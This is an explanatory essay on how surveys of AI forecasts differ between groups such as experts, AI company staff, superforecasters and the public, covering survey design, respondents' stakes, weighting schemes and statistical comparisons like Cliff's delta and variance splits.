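# How forecasts of AI differ between groups of respondents, and whether to weight them by incentives

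## Who is asked about the future of AI, and what each group stands to gain

In surveys about the future of artificial intelligence (AI), respondents forecast when AI systems will reach some ability, or how likely some consequence is. Researchers have run such surveys since at least 2009, at first mostly among specialists, and now also among company employees, economists, experienced forecasters and the general public. Policymakers and journalists rely on the results because there is little other evidence about future events. But the groups often disagree, sometimes widely, and the members of every group have something to gain or lose from the answer.

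In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a comparison between its own staff and a sample of US adults. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of the staff who responded expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults.

How a reader should weigh two such numbers depends on what the reader wants to use them for and how the researchers arrived at them. The staff see new systems before anyone else does, which is a reason to favor their answer, but they also own part of the company, which is a reason to set it aside. Averaging the two numbers gives 65%, which is not the opinion of any actual population.

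### How the surveys work

A survey needs a population, the people whose views are of interest, and a sampling frame, the list of people who could be invited. A good frame exists for the general public. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), written for a poll about elections, describes a standard American one, the Postal Service's address file, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. Pew draws addresses from it at random and invites the adult in each household whose birthday comes next.

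There is no standard list of AI experts, so researchers who survey them must decide who counts as one. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) chooses whom to invite by authorship. For its 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues contacted people who had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI venues. This criterion includes a doctoral student with one accepted paper but excludes an engineer who builds large models at a company and publishes nothing.

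The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025) chose 339 experts whom policymakers would be inclined to consult: highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. They put the same questions to a sample of the public and to superforecasters, who have been highly accurate in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. LEAP surveys the same panelists again over time, whereas ESPAI contacts a new set of authors in each round. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), for example, LEAP panelists answer a question they were first asked in the summer of 2025.

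A subgroup is a set of respondents who share a role or trait, and similar labels can cover different people. "AI company staff" means employees of firms that develop frontier models, the most capable general systems of their day. "Industry" is usually much broader. Only 20 of LEAP's 76 industry respondents worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

Most people invited to take these surveys don't answer. Grace and colleagues heard from 2,778 researchers, 15% of those they contacted. Pew's poll had a response rate of 3%, counting everyone who refused to join its panel or later dropped out. Among the existing panel members whom Pew sampled for that poll, the rate was 87%. A low response rate distorts the results only when the people who answer hold different views from those who don't. Statisticians call this error non-response bias.

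Whether respondents give a forecast as a probability or as a year can greatly affect the result. Grace and colleagues asked about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Half the respondents gave the probability of reaching it within 10, 20 or 50 years. The other half gave the number of years until the probability would reach 10%, 50% or 90%. The even-odds date was 17 years away in the group that gave years and 34 years away in the group that gave probabilities. Respondents were assigned to the two versions at random, so neither knowledge nor self-interest can explain the difference. Surveys of two different groups can easily differ by that much just because the question was phrased differently.

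LEAP's organisers ask forecasters for percentiles when the question is about a number rather than an event. A forecaster's 25th percentile is the value she thinks the true figure has a 25% chance of falling below, and her 50th percentile is her middle guess. Experts forecast the share of US work hours in which people will use generative AI in 2030. Their median middle guess was 18%, and their median 25th percentile was 9%. The typical expert therefore saw about a three-in-four chance that the share would be at least 9%.

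Survey results also depend on how the individual answers are combined. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked, so a few extreme answers hardly move it, but they can move the mean a lot. When Grace and colleagues asked how likely an extremely bad long-run outcome was, such as human extinction, the median was 5% and the mean 9%, because a minority gave very high numbers. Their best-known figure, a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, also comes from averaging. They fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average curve reached 50%. Murphy and colleagues mostly report the median of the panelists' middle guesses, so an ESPAI date and a LEAP median differ in the statistic used as well as in the people asked.

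Anthropic's 91% and 39% are shares of people, not means or medians of probabilities, so the 52-point gap between the groups is not a 52-point difference in probability. Someone who thinks a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 is slightly more likely than not counts towards the 91% just as much as someone who is certain of it. In principle, a small difference in belief could produce a very large difference in shares. If every employee put the chance at 55% and every member of the public put it at 45%, and each answered according to which side of even odds they were on, the shares would be 100% and zero. Nothing suggests that beliefs are actually bunched so tightly.

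### What each group has at stake

A respondent's stake is the money, career prospects or standing they gain or lose if a forecast is believed or comes true. In most groups, these stakes don't all favor the same forecast.

Staff at AI companies have an obvious stake in forecasts of fast progress. Many hold equity, and the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid, in *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, points out that the value of companies in Anthropic's market depends largely on what people expect AI to do later. Staff also chose this work, often over other careers, and presumably don't want to find that it leads nowhere. But fast progress would also bring disruption. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 内部调查*, most of the Anthropic staff expect US unemployment to pass 12% by 2030. It is unclear whether that forecast helps their employer,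 because an investor may take it as a sign of a vast market for automated labour, while a legislator may take it as a reason to intervene.

Academics have reputations and research programmes to defend, but their interests differ. A professor whose students all train large neural networks will find grants easier to win if the method keeps improving, while a colleague who has argued for years that it must stall has a published position to defend. These pressures may partly cancel when forecasts are averaged across a whole field, but that is not a safe assumption.

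Safety researchers study how advanced AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Their funding depends on other people taking the risk seriously, which gives them a reason to report high probabilities of disaster and early dates. But a researcher who predicts catastrophe by a given year and is wrong loses credibility, and one who has invented a safety technique wants it to work. Survey funders deserve the same scrutiny as respondents. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has paid for much research on AI risk, supported both the ESPAI paper and LEAP, and Anthropic polled its own employees.

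Economists bring professional expectations that they held before looking at AI in particular. Murphy and colleagues note that in standard economic models, rapid technological change has no lasting effect on employment. This expectation may simply be knowledge drawn from earlier waves of automation, and is not itself a stake. But economists do have a stake in their standing among colleagues who share the expectation, which a forecast of permanent mass unemployment could damage. They also have an incentive to disagree with those colleagues, because doing so attracts newspaper interviews.

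Superforecasters have a record to protect. Most of those in LEAP earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Their record gives them a reason to be accurate, which is desirable in any respondent, but only when a question resolves while the record still matters. A forecast for 2060 won't be scored in time to affect them, so a moderate answer that looks sensible today carries little risk. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by a nonprofit that gives career advice, adds that skill at near-term political questions may not carry over to long-term and radically novel ones.

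The public has jobs at risk. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reported a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos in which 65% of Americans saw a high risk that AI will eliminate many jobs. WSOC-TV's *Everyday Americans are much more pessimistic about AI than the experts* covered a Pew survey in which only 24% of the public expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with more than three-quarters of AI experts. Fear of losing work could push forecasts in either direction. Worried people may find rapid progress easy to imagine, or they may prefer to believe that AI will never be able to do their job.

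A critic can find an interest behind almost any answer. In a 2022 forecasting exercise that Grace and colleagues summarise, 15 specialists in threats to human survival gave a median probability of 4.75% that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and 88 superforecasters gave 0.38%. A critic can attribute the higher number to the specialists' grants, or the lower one to the superforecasters' interest in protecting their reputation for not being carried away. Both explanations fit the figures, but neither is evidence about who is right. A stake in the answer is a reason to check for bias but does not prove it.

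It is hard to check how stakes affect forecasts because people with different stakes also differ in other ways. An Anthropic employee has equity, but also early access to unreleased models and a larger budget for AI tools, as IT之家 noted, while ordinary American workers more often do manual or service work that AI affects less. 80,000 Hours grants that company leaders are selected for optimism and have every reason to talk up their own work, but it doesn't dismiss their forecasts, because they have the best view of the next generation of systems and have been among the most accurate about recent progress. Murphy and colleagues found only small and rarely significant differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry experts and policy specialists, which is some evidence that stakes don't determine everything, since these groups have different interests. This evidence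 is weak for company staff in particular, because few of the industry experts worked at leading AI firms.

### Three purposes of weighting

People who distrust a gap between groups' forecasts often propose weighting the answers, so that some count more than others, but they can mean quite different things by "weighting".

Pollsters weight answers to make a sample representative. Pew invited extra Hispanic, Asian and young adults to its 2026 poll to get more precise estimates for those groups, then weighted their answers down to match each group's share of the population. Pollsters do this to describe what a population thinks, so the weights don't depend on whether anyone's opinion is correct.

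Forecasting researchers weight people's answers to make a prediction more accurate. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, a study of forecasting competitions, found that psychological test scores helped identify good forecasters early on, but past performance became the stronger guide as results accumulated. Researchers could use such information to set performance weights, which give more influence to people who did well on questions with known answers, so a group that makes up 1% of the population might deserve half the weight.

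Some people want to give less weight to forecasts from interested parties. One possible reason is that people with equity err in a predictable direction. Discounting their forecasts would then be an attempt at accuracy, and it would require evidence of the error. Another possible reason is the principle that nobody should be judge in their own cause, which requires no such evidence. A judge steps down from a relative's trial without anyone first showing that she would have ruled wrongly. Similarly, a public body might decline to rely on a company's staff even though they could be the best forecasters available.

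An invented example shows how much these aims can differ. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, 200 at AI companies and 800 at universities. A survey gets 100 answers, 10 from company researchers and 90 from academics. On average, the company researchers put the chance of some breakthrough by 2030 at 80%, and the academics put it at 40%. The company researchers did much better on earlier questions, so an analyst interested in accuracy gives them 60% of the total weight. An analyst worried about equity counts each of them as half a person.

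| Aim | Company researchers' share of the weight | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None: every answer counts once | 10% | 44% |
| Represent the field | 20% | 48% |
| Improve accuracy | 60% | 64% |
| Discount interested parties | 5% | 42% |

Weighting for representativeness doubles the company researchers' share because too few of them replied. Weighting for accuracy multiplies it by six, and discounting their answers cuts it roughly in half. If 40 of the 100 answers came from companies instead, the unweighted average would be 56%. Weighting for representativeness would then halve the company researchers' share, from 40% to 20%, while weighting for accuracy would still raise it, to 60%. An analyst who says only that she "weighted the results" therefore doesn't tell readers which of these adjustments she made.

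The same goes for Anthropic's two figures. The company's staff are such a tiny fraction of US adults that the estimate of what Americans expect stays at 39% whatever the staff think. A reader who discards the staff's answers because of their equity also ends up at 39%, and may wrongly think the polling method justifies doing so. Weighting the public sample to match the US population, as Anthropic's pollsters did, can't show whether the staff are biased or whether the public is right about 2030.

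## Measuring how far groups differ

Anyone trying to explain or correct for a gap between groups first needs to know how big it is. LEAP is a convenient example because it put the same questions to 339 experts in four categories, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

### Assigning people to groups

An analyst should decide how to assign respondents to groups before looking at their forecasts. Otherwise it is easy to put respondents who are hard to classify in whichever group makes the gap look clearer.

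Murphy and colleagues built their invitation lists from highly cited papers, economics conferences, the contributor lists of large models and the staff of policy institutes. They then reclassified the people who enrolled by the main affiliation each reported, so a computer scientist invited for her papers counts as "industry" if she now works at an AI company. The final panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 industry employees, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists.

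Grouping respondents by current employer makes sense for studying financial stakes, since salaries and shares usually come from the employer, but it works less well for studying knowledge. A professor who left a leading company last year still knows what she learned there, and may still own shares in it. LEAP's industry category is also very mixed. It includes 20 people at five leading companies, 21 who worked at other large or well-funded AI firms or had helped to build a leading language model, and 35 who came in through the research literature, referrals or other routes.

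### Medians, ranks and Cliff's delta

The simplest comparison is between medians. LEAP's forecasters estimated what share of US ride-hailing trips driverless cars will provide in 2030. The share was about 0.27% in late 2024. The median expert said 20% and the median member of the public said 12%. The two groups' answers overlap a lot, which the medians don't show. The middle half of the experts gave answers between 10% and 40%, and the middle half of the public between 5% and 29%.

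The Mann-Whitney test accounts for the overlap. The analyst pools both groups' answers, ranks them from lowest to highest, and checks whether one group has more of the high ranks than expected by chance. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if both groups' answers came from the same distribution. By convention, researchers call a difference significant when p is below 0.05. The test uses only the order of the answers, so a few extreme forecasts can't dominate the result.

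Cliff's delta measures the size of the gap between two groups, whereas a p-value also depends on the size of the sample. To compute delta, the analyst compares every member of group A with every member of group B, counts the pairs in which A's forecast is higher, subtracts the number in which it is lower, and divides by the total number of pairs.

If group A's forecasts are 20, 30 and 40 and group B's are 10, 25 and 35, there are nine ways to pair a forecast from A with one from B. A's 20 is higher than one of B's forecasts, its 30 is higher than two, and its 40 is higher than all three. A's forecast is therefore higher in six pairs and lower in three, so delta is (6 − 3) / 9, or 0.33. Delta would be 1 if A's forecast were higher in every pair, −1 if B's were, and 0 if each group had the higher forecast in the same number of pairs. Ties count for neither group.

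The Mann-Whitney test uses the same count of wins, here six. There are 20 equally likely ways to assign six ranks to two groups of three, and 14 of them produce a split at least as uneven as this one, so p is 0.70. Even if A had won all nine pairs, p would be 0.10, so with three people in each group no gap can be significant at the 0.05 level.

Delta averages 0.16 for LEAP's experts against the public. Murphy and colleagues describe this as a random expert being 16% more likely than a random member of the public to predict faster progress, compared with chance. If there were no ties, the expert would give the higher forecast in 58% of pairs and the member of the public in 42%. This doesn't mean that the experts' forecasts are 16% higher. For driverless trips in 2027, delta was also 0.16, and the median forecast was 7% among experts and 5% among the public.

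Delta also doesn't measure how far apart the groups' answers are. If the 40 in group A became a 90, delta would still be 0.33, so an analyst should report it alongside the medians.

### How much of the variation lies between groups

Delta compares two groups at a time. To measure how much group membership matters across a whole sample, an analyst can split the variance, which is the average squared distance of the forecasts from their mean.

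Suppose two industry employees forecast 20% and 60%, and two economists forecast 10% and 50%. The group means are 40% and 30%, and the overall mean is 35%. Each person's difference from the overall mean is their difference from their own group's mean plus that group mean's difference from the overall mean. For the first industry employee, −15 = −20 + 5. Squaring both sides gives 225 = 400 + 25 − 200, where the last term is twice the product of −20 and 5. For the second, 25 = 20 + 5, which gives 625 = 400 + 25 + 200.

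The −200 and the +200 cancel. They always do within a group, because distances from a group's own mean add up to zero. Averaging what remains over all four people gives a within-group variance of 400 and a between-group variance of 25, which add up to the total of 425. In general, if group g makes up a share w of the respondents and has mean m_g and variance s_g², and the overall mean is m,

total variance = sum of w × s_g² + sum of w × (m_g − m)².

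The between-group share in the example is 25/425, or 6%. Although the group averages are ten points apart, knowing someone's group removes very little of the uncertainty about their answer. The share also depends on how many people each group contains. If industry employees made up only a tenth of the sample, with the same means and variances, the between-group part would fall to 9 and its share to about 2%. In practice, the share is never exactly zero. Sorting 339 people into four groups at random would, on average, produce a share of just under 1%.

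Murphy and colleagues publish a similar split for individuals rather than groups. They attribute 49% of the total variation in expert forecasts to uncertainty within forecasters and 51% to disagreement between them. They fit a smooth curve to the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles that each person gave, mix all the curves into one pooled distribution, and apply the same formula. The "within" part comes from the spread of each person's own curve.

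The 51% therefore includes economists disagreeing with other economists, so it is not evidence that professions or employers differ. Measuring how much they differ would require splitting the 51% into differences between category averages and differences among members of the same category. If category accounted for 2% of the disagreement, it would account for about 1% of the total variation.

The split between uncertainty and disagreement also changes with the question and the population. For the share of work hours in which people use generative AI, individual forecasters' uncertainty made up 65% of the variation in experts' forecasts for 2025 and 53% for 2030. Among the public, it made up 37% across all questions. These figures depend partly on the shape of the fitted curves, because forecasters gave no information about their expectations below their 25th percentile or above their 75th.

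Researchers can also split variance by subject. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) separated disagreement about how fast AI will progress from disagreement about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. The second accounted for most of the experts' disagreement about economic outcomes. Two groups can therefore expect similar progress in AI but give very different forecasts for growth or employment.

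### LEAP's experts, superforecasters and public

Summarising a gap over many questions requires deciding which answers count as expecting more progress. Murphy and colleagues found a clear direction for 68 forecasts, from 14 questions with several dates and percentiles each. They left out employment because more advanced AI could come with either more jobs or fewer. Direction is harder to assign in later waves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers catastrophes and democratic backsliding, and its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers deaths and life expectancy. A high number on such a question may reflect a respondent's views on politics or medicine as much as on AI.

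Some results from the first three waves show how much the gaps vary. A positive delta means experts gave the higher forecasts.

| Forecast | Experts (median) | Public | Superforecasters | Delta, experts v public | Delta, experts v superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless share of ride-hailing trips, 2027 | 7% | 5% | 2% | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| Driverless share of ride-hailing trips, 2030 | 20% | 12% | 8% | 0.26 | 0.37 |
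| AI-discovered share of sales of recently approved drugs, 2040 | 25% | 15% | 45% | 0.28 | −0.23 |

The public predicted significantly less progress than the experts in 71% of the 68 forecasts and significantly more in 21%. The remaining 9% showed no significant difference. With well over a thousand respondents, the test detects even small gaps, such as a delta of only 0.085 for the 25th percentile of driverless trips in 2027. The 71% is good evidence that the public usually predicts less progress than the experts, but the average delta of 0.16 is a better guide to the size of the gap.

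On the two questions in the table, the gap between experts and the public is also much wider at the top of their ranges than at the bottom. For driverless trips in 2030, delta was 0.12 for the 25th percentile, 0.26 for the median and 0.35 for the 75th percentile. For drug sales in 2040, the corresponding values were 0.12, 0.28 and 0.37.

A single average can also hide a reversal. The public expected AI-discovered drugs to make up a larger share of sales by 2027 than the experts did (2.5% against 1.6%), but a smaller share by 2040. Averaging the two differences would suggest that the groups nearly agreed. Knowledge of the industry may explain the reversal. One expert with a low forecast noted that approval typically takes more than ten years and that no AI-discovered drug seemed to have entered the last phase of trials.

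Differences in effort could also produce a gap. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, the median member of the public 29 and the median superforecaster 90. To check whether careless or confused answers explained the public's lower forecasts, Murphy and colleagues took 832 members of the public who had answered 24 forecasting questions in an earlier project and split them into two equal groups by accuracy. The groups didn't differ significantly on 50% of the forecasts. The more accurate group expected less progress on 28% and more on 22%. Poor forecasting skill therefore doesn't seem to explain the public's lower forecasts, although all 832 were unusually engaged survey-takers.

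Superforecasters were closer to the experts. They differed significantly in only about 30% of the forecasts, nearly always by expecting less, and the average delta was 0.098. But with only 60 superforecasters, a delta has to reach about 0.16 to be significant, so some of the apparent agreement may come from the small sample.

In all these comparisons, Murphy and colleagues weight the medians to match their target population but use the raw answers for the tests and deltas. A median gap and the p-value beside it are therefore based on slightly different samples.

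### Do the expert categories really agree?

Murphy and colleagues also compared the four expert categories (computer scientists, economists, industry employees and policy specialists) with one another. Comparing all six pairs on 68 forecasts took 408 tests, of which 32 (7.8%) were significant. The researchers concluded that the categories did not differ systematically. In their view, this casts doubt on the popular idea that economists are sceptical about AI and company employees enthusiastic.

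At a threshold of 5%, about 20 of 408 tests would come out significant even if the categories were identical. The tests are far from independent, because one economist's 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles for the same question go into separate tests, and an unusual set of economists affects three of the six pairs at once. If the tests were independent, chance would produce 32 or more significant results (7.8%) only about once in a hundred surveys. If they contained only as much information as 42 independent tests, three for each question, the same rate would be unremarkable.

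To account for the correlations, an analyst can shuffle the category labels among the experts, keeping each person's answers together, and rerun all 408 tests. After a few thousand shuffles, the p-value is the share that give 32 or more significant results.

A more serious problem is that the tests may be too weak. Failing to find a difference is informative only if the test would probably have detected a real one. When two groups of sizes m and n don't differ, the standard error of delta is roughly the square root of (m + n + 1) / (3 × m × n), which is 0.098 for two groups of 70. With groups of that size, the observed delta must exceed about 0.19 to be significant, and the true delta must be about 0.27 for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

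The average gap between experts and the public, 0.16, is smaller than that. If two expert categories differed by 0.16, a test would detect the difference little more than a third of the time. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons have less power than the others. Their power fell further in the later waves, because the number of experts completing the survey dropped by 23% between the first wave and the second.

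Still, the count of 32 significant tests is decent evidence against a large gap on every question. If one category differed from the other three by a delta of 0.16 on every forecast, about 86 of the 408 tests should be significant on average. A delta of about 0.07 on every forecast would be enough to produce the 32 that LEAP found. The results are also compatible with large gaps on a few questions.

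They are also little help in judging how staff at the leading companies differ. Because delta is an average over pairs, the delta for the industry category is a weighted average of the deltas for its parts. If the delta from economists were a large 0.40 for the 20 employees of the five leading companies and zero for the other 56 industry respondents, the category's delta would be only 0.11. Testing the 20 separately wouldn't help much, since a comparison of 20 people with 68 economists can reliably detect only a delta of about 0.41 or more.

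It is therefore fair to say that LEAP found no systematic difference, but not that none exists. To support the stronger claim, an analyst would choose the smallest delta that matters, say 0.10, and show that the whole confidence interval lies between −0.10 and 0.10. With a 95% interval, this takes roughly 260 people in each group, even if the observed delta is exactly zero.

Karger and colleagues provide some separate evidence of broad agreement, at least on one outcome. They surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public, and the median respondent in each group expected annual GDP growth of 2.5% by 2030. But groups with the same median can differ in spread, and forecasters who all start from the same official projections of about 2% may give similar forecasts whatever they think of AI.

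### Fitting and averaging

The comparisons above use respondents' answers more or less as given. A headline figure such as "50% by 2047" requires more processing, which can create or remove a gap between groups.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 ESPAI answers to see how much these choices mattered. The ESPAI team had fitted gamma curves, which have only two adjustable parameters and so usually can't pass through all three of a respondent's points. For one respondent, who put the probability at 90% within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with ones that matched every point exactly, the overall result hardly changed. A bad fit might matter more in a subgroup of 20 people, where one curve is 5% of the data.

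The method of averaging mattered far more. The ESPAI team's mean probability of high-level machine intelligence reached 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. Adamczewski used the median instead, with little confidence that it was better, and also merged in the answers to a similar question about automating every occupation. His combined forecast reached the same levels in 2048, 2073 and 2103. Part of the delay comes from the occupations question, which drew much later dates. But for every milestone that Adamczewski plotted, the median reached low probabilities later than the mean and high probabilities earlier, because a minority who expect early success raise the mean at first and a minority of doubters lower it later.

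The choice of summary statistic can change which of two groups appears more optimistic. Suppose five company employees put the probability of some breakthrough at 5%, 5%, 5%, 5% and 80%, and five academics all say 15%. The employees have the higher mean (20% against 15%) but the lower median (5% against 15%), and Cliff's delta also places them lower, at −0.60. All these figures are correct, but a summary that doesn't show that four employees are more sceptical than the academics and one is far more optimistic will mislead some readers.

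Averaging can also hide a gap. Adamczewski compares one pair of forecasts, 1% and 10%, with another, 0.1% and 10%. Their ordinary means are almost the same, at 5.5% and 5.05%. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.2% and 1.0%, because it treats the step from 1% to 0.1% as a roughly tenfold change. This matters for rare events such as human extinction, where a very sceptical group and a fairly sceptical one can have similar ordinary means. However, a single forecast of exactly zero makes the geometric result zero, and so many of the fitted ESPAI probabilities were practically 0 or 1 that Adamczewski couldn't use the method for the main results.

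When a gap between groups appears in both the mean and the median, it probably isn't caused by how the answers were averaged. It also helps to show the spread within each group, which can be wide. In Adamczewski's version of the ESPAI results, the middle half of the researchers gave probabilities between 1% and 60% for full automation by 2048, and most surveys would treat all the researchers as a single group.

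### Forecasting what other panelists will say

A gap can also come from what respondents were asked to predict. In LEAP's first wave, forecasters read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. They then predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at that time, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23% among experts, 26% among the public and 14% among superforecasters. The first version of the LEAP paper, in November 2025, presented the experts' 23% as the probability they gave to rapid progress, rather than as a predicted share of panelists.

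Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum objected within days. A post there, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), compared the problem to an election, in which a candidate's expected share of the vote is very different from the chance of winning. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal calculated how far the chance of rapid progress could be from the chance that the panel chooses "rapid". A forecaster might give rapid progress a 23% chance, and think the panel will choose "rapid" with 90% probability if it happens and 20% probability if it doesn't. Her chance of the panel choosing "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%.

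The same arithmetic applies if the 90% and 20% are shares of panelists. Her expected share is 36%, although she gives rapid progress itself only a 23% chance. Her best answer is 36% under LEAP's squared-error scoring, which rewards reporting the average, but it would be 20%, the more likely of the two outcomes, if scores were based on absolute error. titotal doubts that many people worked any of this out during a long survey, and one superforecaster admitted misreading the question.

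Comparing groups is harder because an answer now depends on two beliefs, one about AI and one about the panel. A member of the public might also give rapid progress a 23% chance but suspect that AI experts exaggerate. If she expects 95% of them to choose "rapid" if it happens and 40% if it doesn't, her answer should be about 53%. Her answer would then differ from the first forecaster's by 17 points, even though they agree on the chance of rapid progress.

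This was one of the few questions on which the public appeared to expect faster progress than the experts. When forecasters in the same wave gave direct probabilities for AI's impact by 2040, experts expected more than the public, as they usually do. Experts gave a 32% chance that AI would be at least as important as the printing press or the Industrial Revolution, and the public gave 22%. The scenario question is therefore weak evidence that the public expects rapid progress more than experts do.

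The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the criticism of its wording. By early December 2025 the paper stated that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The researchers defended the question itself, because nobody can score a forecast of "rapid progress" in 2030 without an agreed way to decide whether it happened, and a panel vote provides one. They also pointed out that several other pieces of evidence support each of the paper's main findings. Both points seem fair. titotal suggested asking for the direct probability as well, and using the panel question for scoring.

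The forum post raised another objection, which the correction doesn't address. Even the slow scenario includes household robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes, and the post's author thought such an ambitious minimum might push everyone's answers upwards. A LEAP author replied that "best matching" leaves room for people who expect less, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already arrived. If respondents disagree that much about what AI could already do in 2025, that disagreement could lead two groups to choose different scenarios for 2030.

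### Answers go out of date

The order of the groups can also change between waves. In LEAP's first three waves, superforecasters tended to expect slightly less progress than experts. In the eighth, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, they expected some milestones sooner than experts did. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, as measured by the evaluation group METR. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

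Superforecasters also expected artificial general intelligence slightly earlier than experts did, with a median date of 2047 against 2050. That three-year gap is small beside the median expert's range of 2039 to 2065 between the 25th and 75th percentiles. The survey defined artificial general intelligence as a system that outperforms very good professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labour. Here too, respondents were predicting when most LEAP panelists would agree that such a system exists.

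A change like this could mean that different people answered. To rule that out, the institute compared the answers of people who took part in both the first and eighth waves. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade" and 8 a "technology of the century". The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. In nine months the gap between experts and superforecasters roughly halved, from 0.36 to 0.17, and the gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81.

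Forecasts can differ between groups partly because the groups answered at different times, even within a three-week survey. When the eighth wave opened, the best model could complete tasks of about an hour and a half with 80% success. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public, so someone who answered on May 9 could have known that the public's figure was already too low. If one group tends to reply early and another waits for the last reminder, part of the gap between them comes from news that the early group hadn't seen. An analyst can check for this by comparing only the answers that arrived in the same week.

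## Differences among researchers, economists and policy specialists

LEAP found no systematic difference between the forecasts of its four categories of expert. Other researchers have grouped specialists by the conferences they attend, the region where they studied and how much they had thought about the question, and some of these groupings show much larger differences.

### Researchers who aim at general intelligence

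The earliest comparison, *Group Differences in AI Predictions* (last updated in 2020), uses public statements instead of a survey. AI Impacts, the research group behind ESPAI, sorted a collection of published predictions by who had made them, then estimated the first year by which each person seemed to think human-level AI was more likely than not to exist. Among predictions made since 2000, the median was 2033 for people working specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI), 2051 for other AI researchers, 2031 for futurists and 2101 for everyone else.

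The 18-year gap between the two kinds of researcher narrowed to about five years among the most optimistic members of each group and widened to at least sixty years among the least optimistic.

This is weak evidence about what most researchers believed, because people choose whether to publish a prediction, and those with unusual views have more reason to do so. The predictions also span at least 12 years. Müller and Bostrom (2016) mention in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that forecasts of AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, whenever people make them. Someone who always predicted 25 years ahead would have said 2026 in 2001 and 2038 in 2013. If AGI researchers made more of the early predictions, that difference in timing would explain part of the gap.

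People surveyed at a 2009 conference on AGI also gave earlier dates than those at AI@50, a 2006 anniversary conference at Dartmouth College that many prominent AI researchers attended. Müller and Bostrom obtained the unpublished results of votes at AI@50, where 100 of the 123 voters thought that machines able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence were more than 50 years away or would never exist. At the AGI conference, 21 people gave 2040 as the even-odds date for a machine passing a Turing test, which requires it to pass for a human in conversation. The two questions differ too much to measure the gap between the groups.

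In 2012 and 2013 Müller and Bostrom put the same questions to four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two linked meetings on AGI in Oxford, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most cited living authors in AI. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a system that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. ESPAI's organisers later used the same term for machines that beat humans at every task.

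Respondents also answered two questions that assumed such a system will exist at some point. One asked how likely machines are to greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of that point. The other asked respondents to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

| Group | Replies | Even-odds year (median) | Far beyond humans within 30 years (median) | Extremely bad outcome (mean) |
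|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
| 100 most cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 8% |

The groups' even-odds years were within a decade of each other, but individuals differed much more. The standard deviation within each group was more than a century, although much of that came from a few people who named very distant years. The groups disagreed more about what would happen next. Weighted by the number of replies, the average probability of an existential catastrophe was about 22% in the two conference groups and about 7% in the other two.

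Müller and Bostrom describe this as a difference between "theoretical" and "technical" groups. That label doesn't fit very well, because they also report that the vast majority of the AGI participants do technical work, and those participants gave the highest probability of catastrophe. The first two groups had also attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted, so they knew who was asking and had presumably found the long-term future of AI interesting enough to travel for. They replied at much higher rates than the others.

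Groups that expect high-level machine intelligence at about the same time can still differ in how much they worry about the outcome. According to Müller and Bostrom, the participants in the philosophy conference were often critical of claims that AI would progress easily. They gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by about the same year as the most cited authors did, but they gave catastrophe more than twice the probability.

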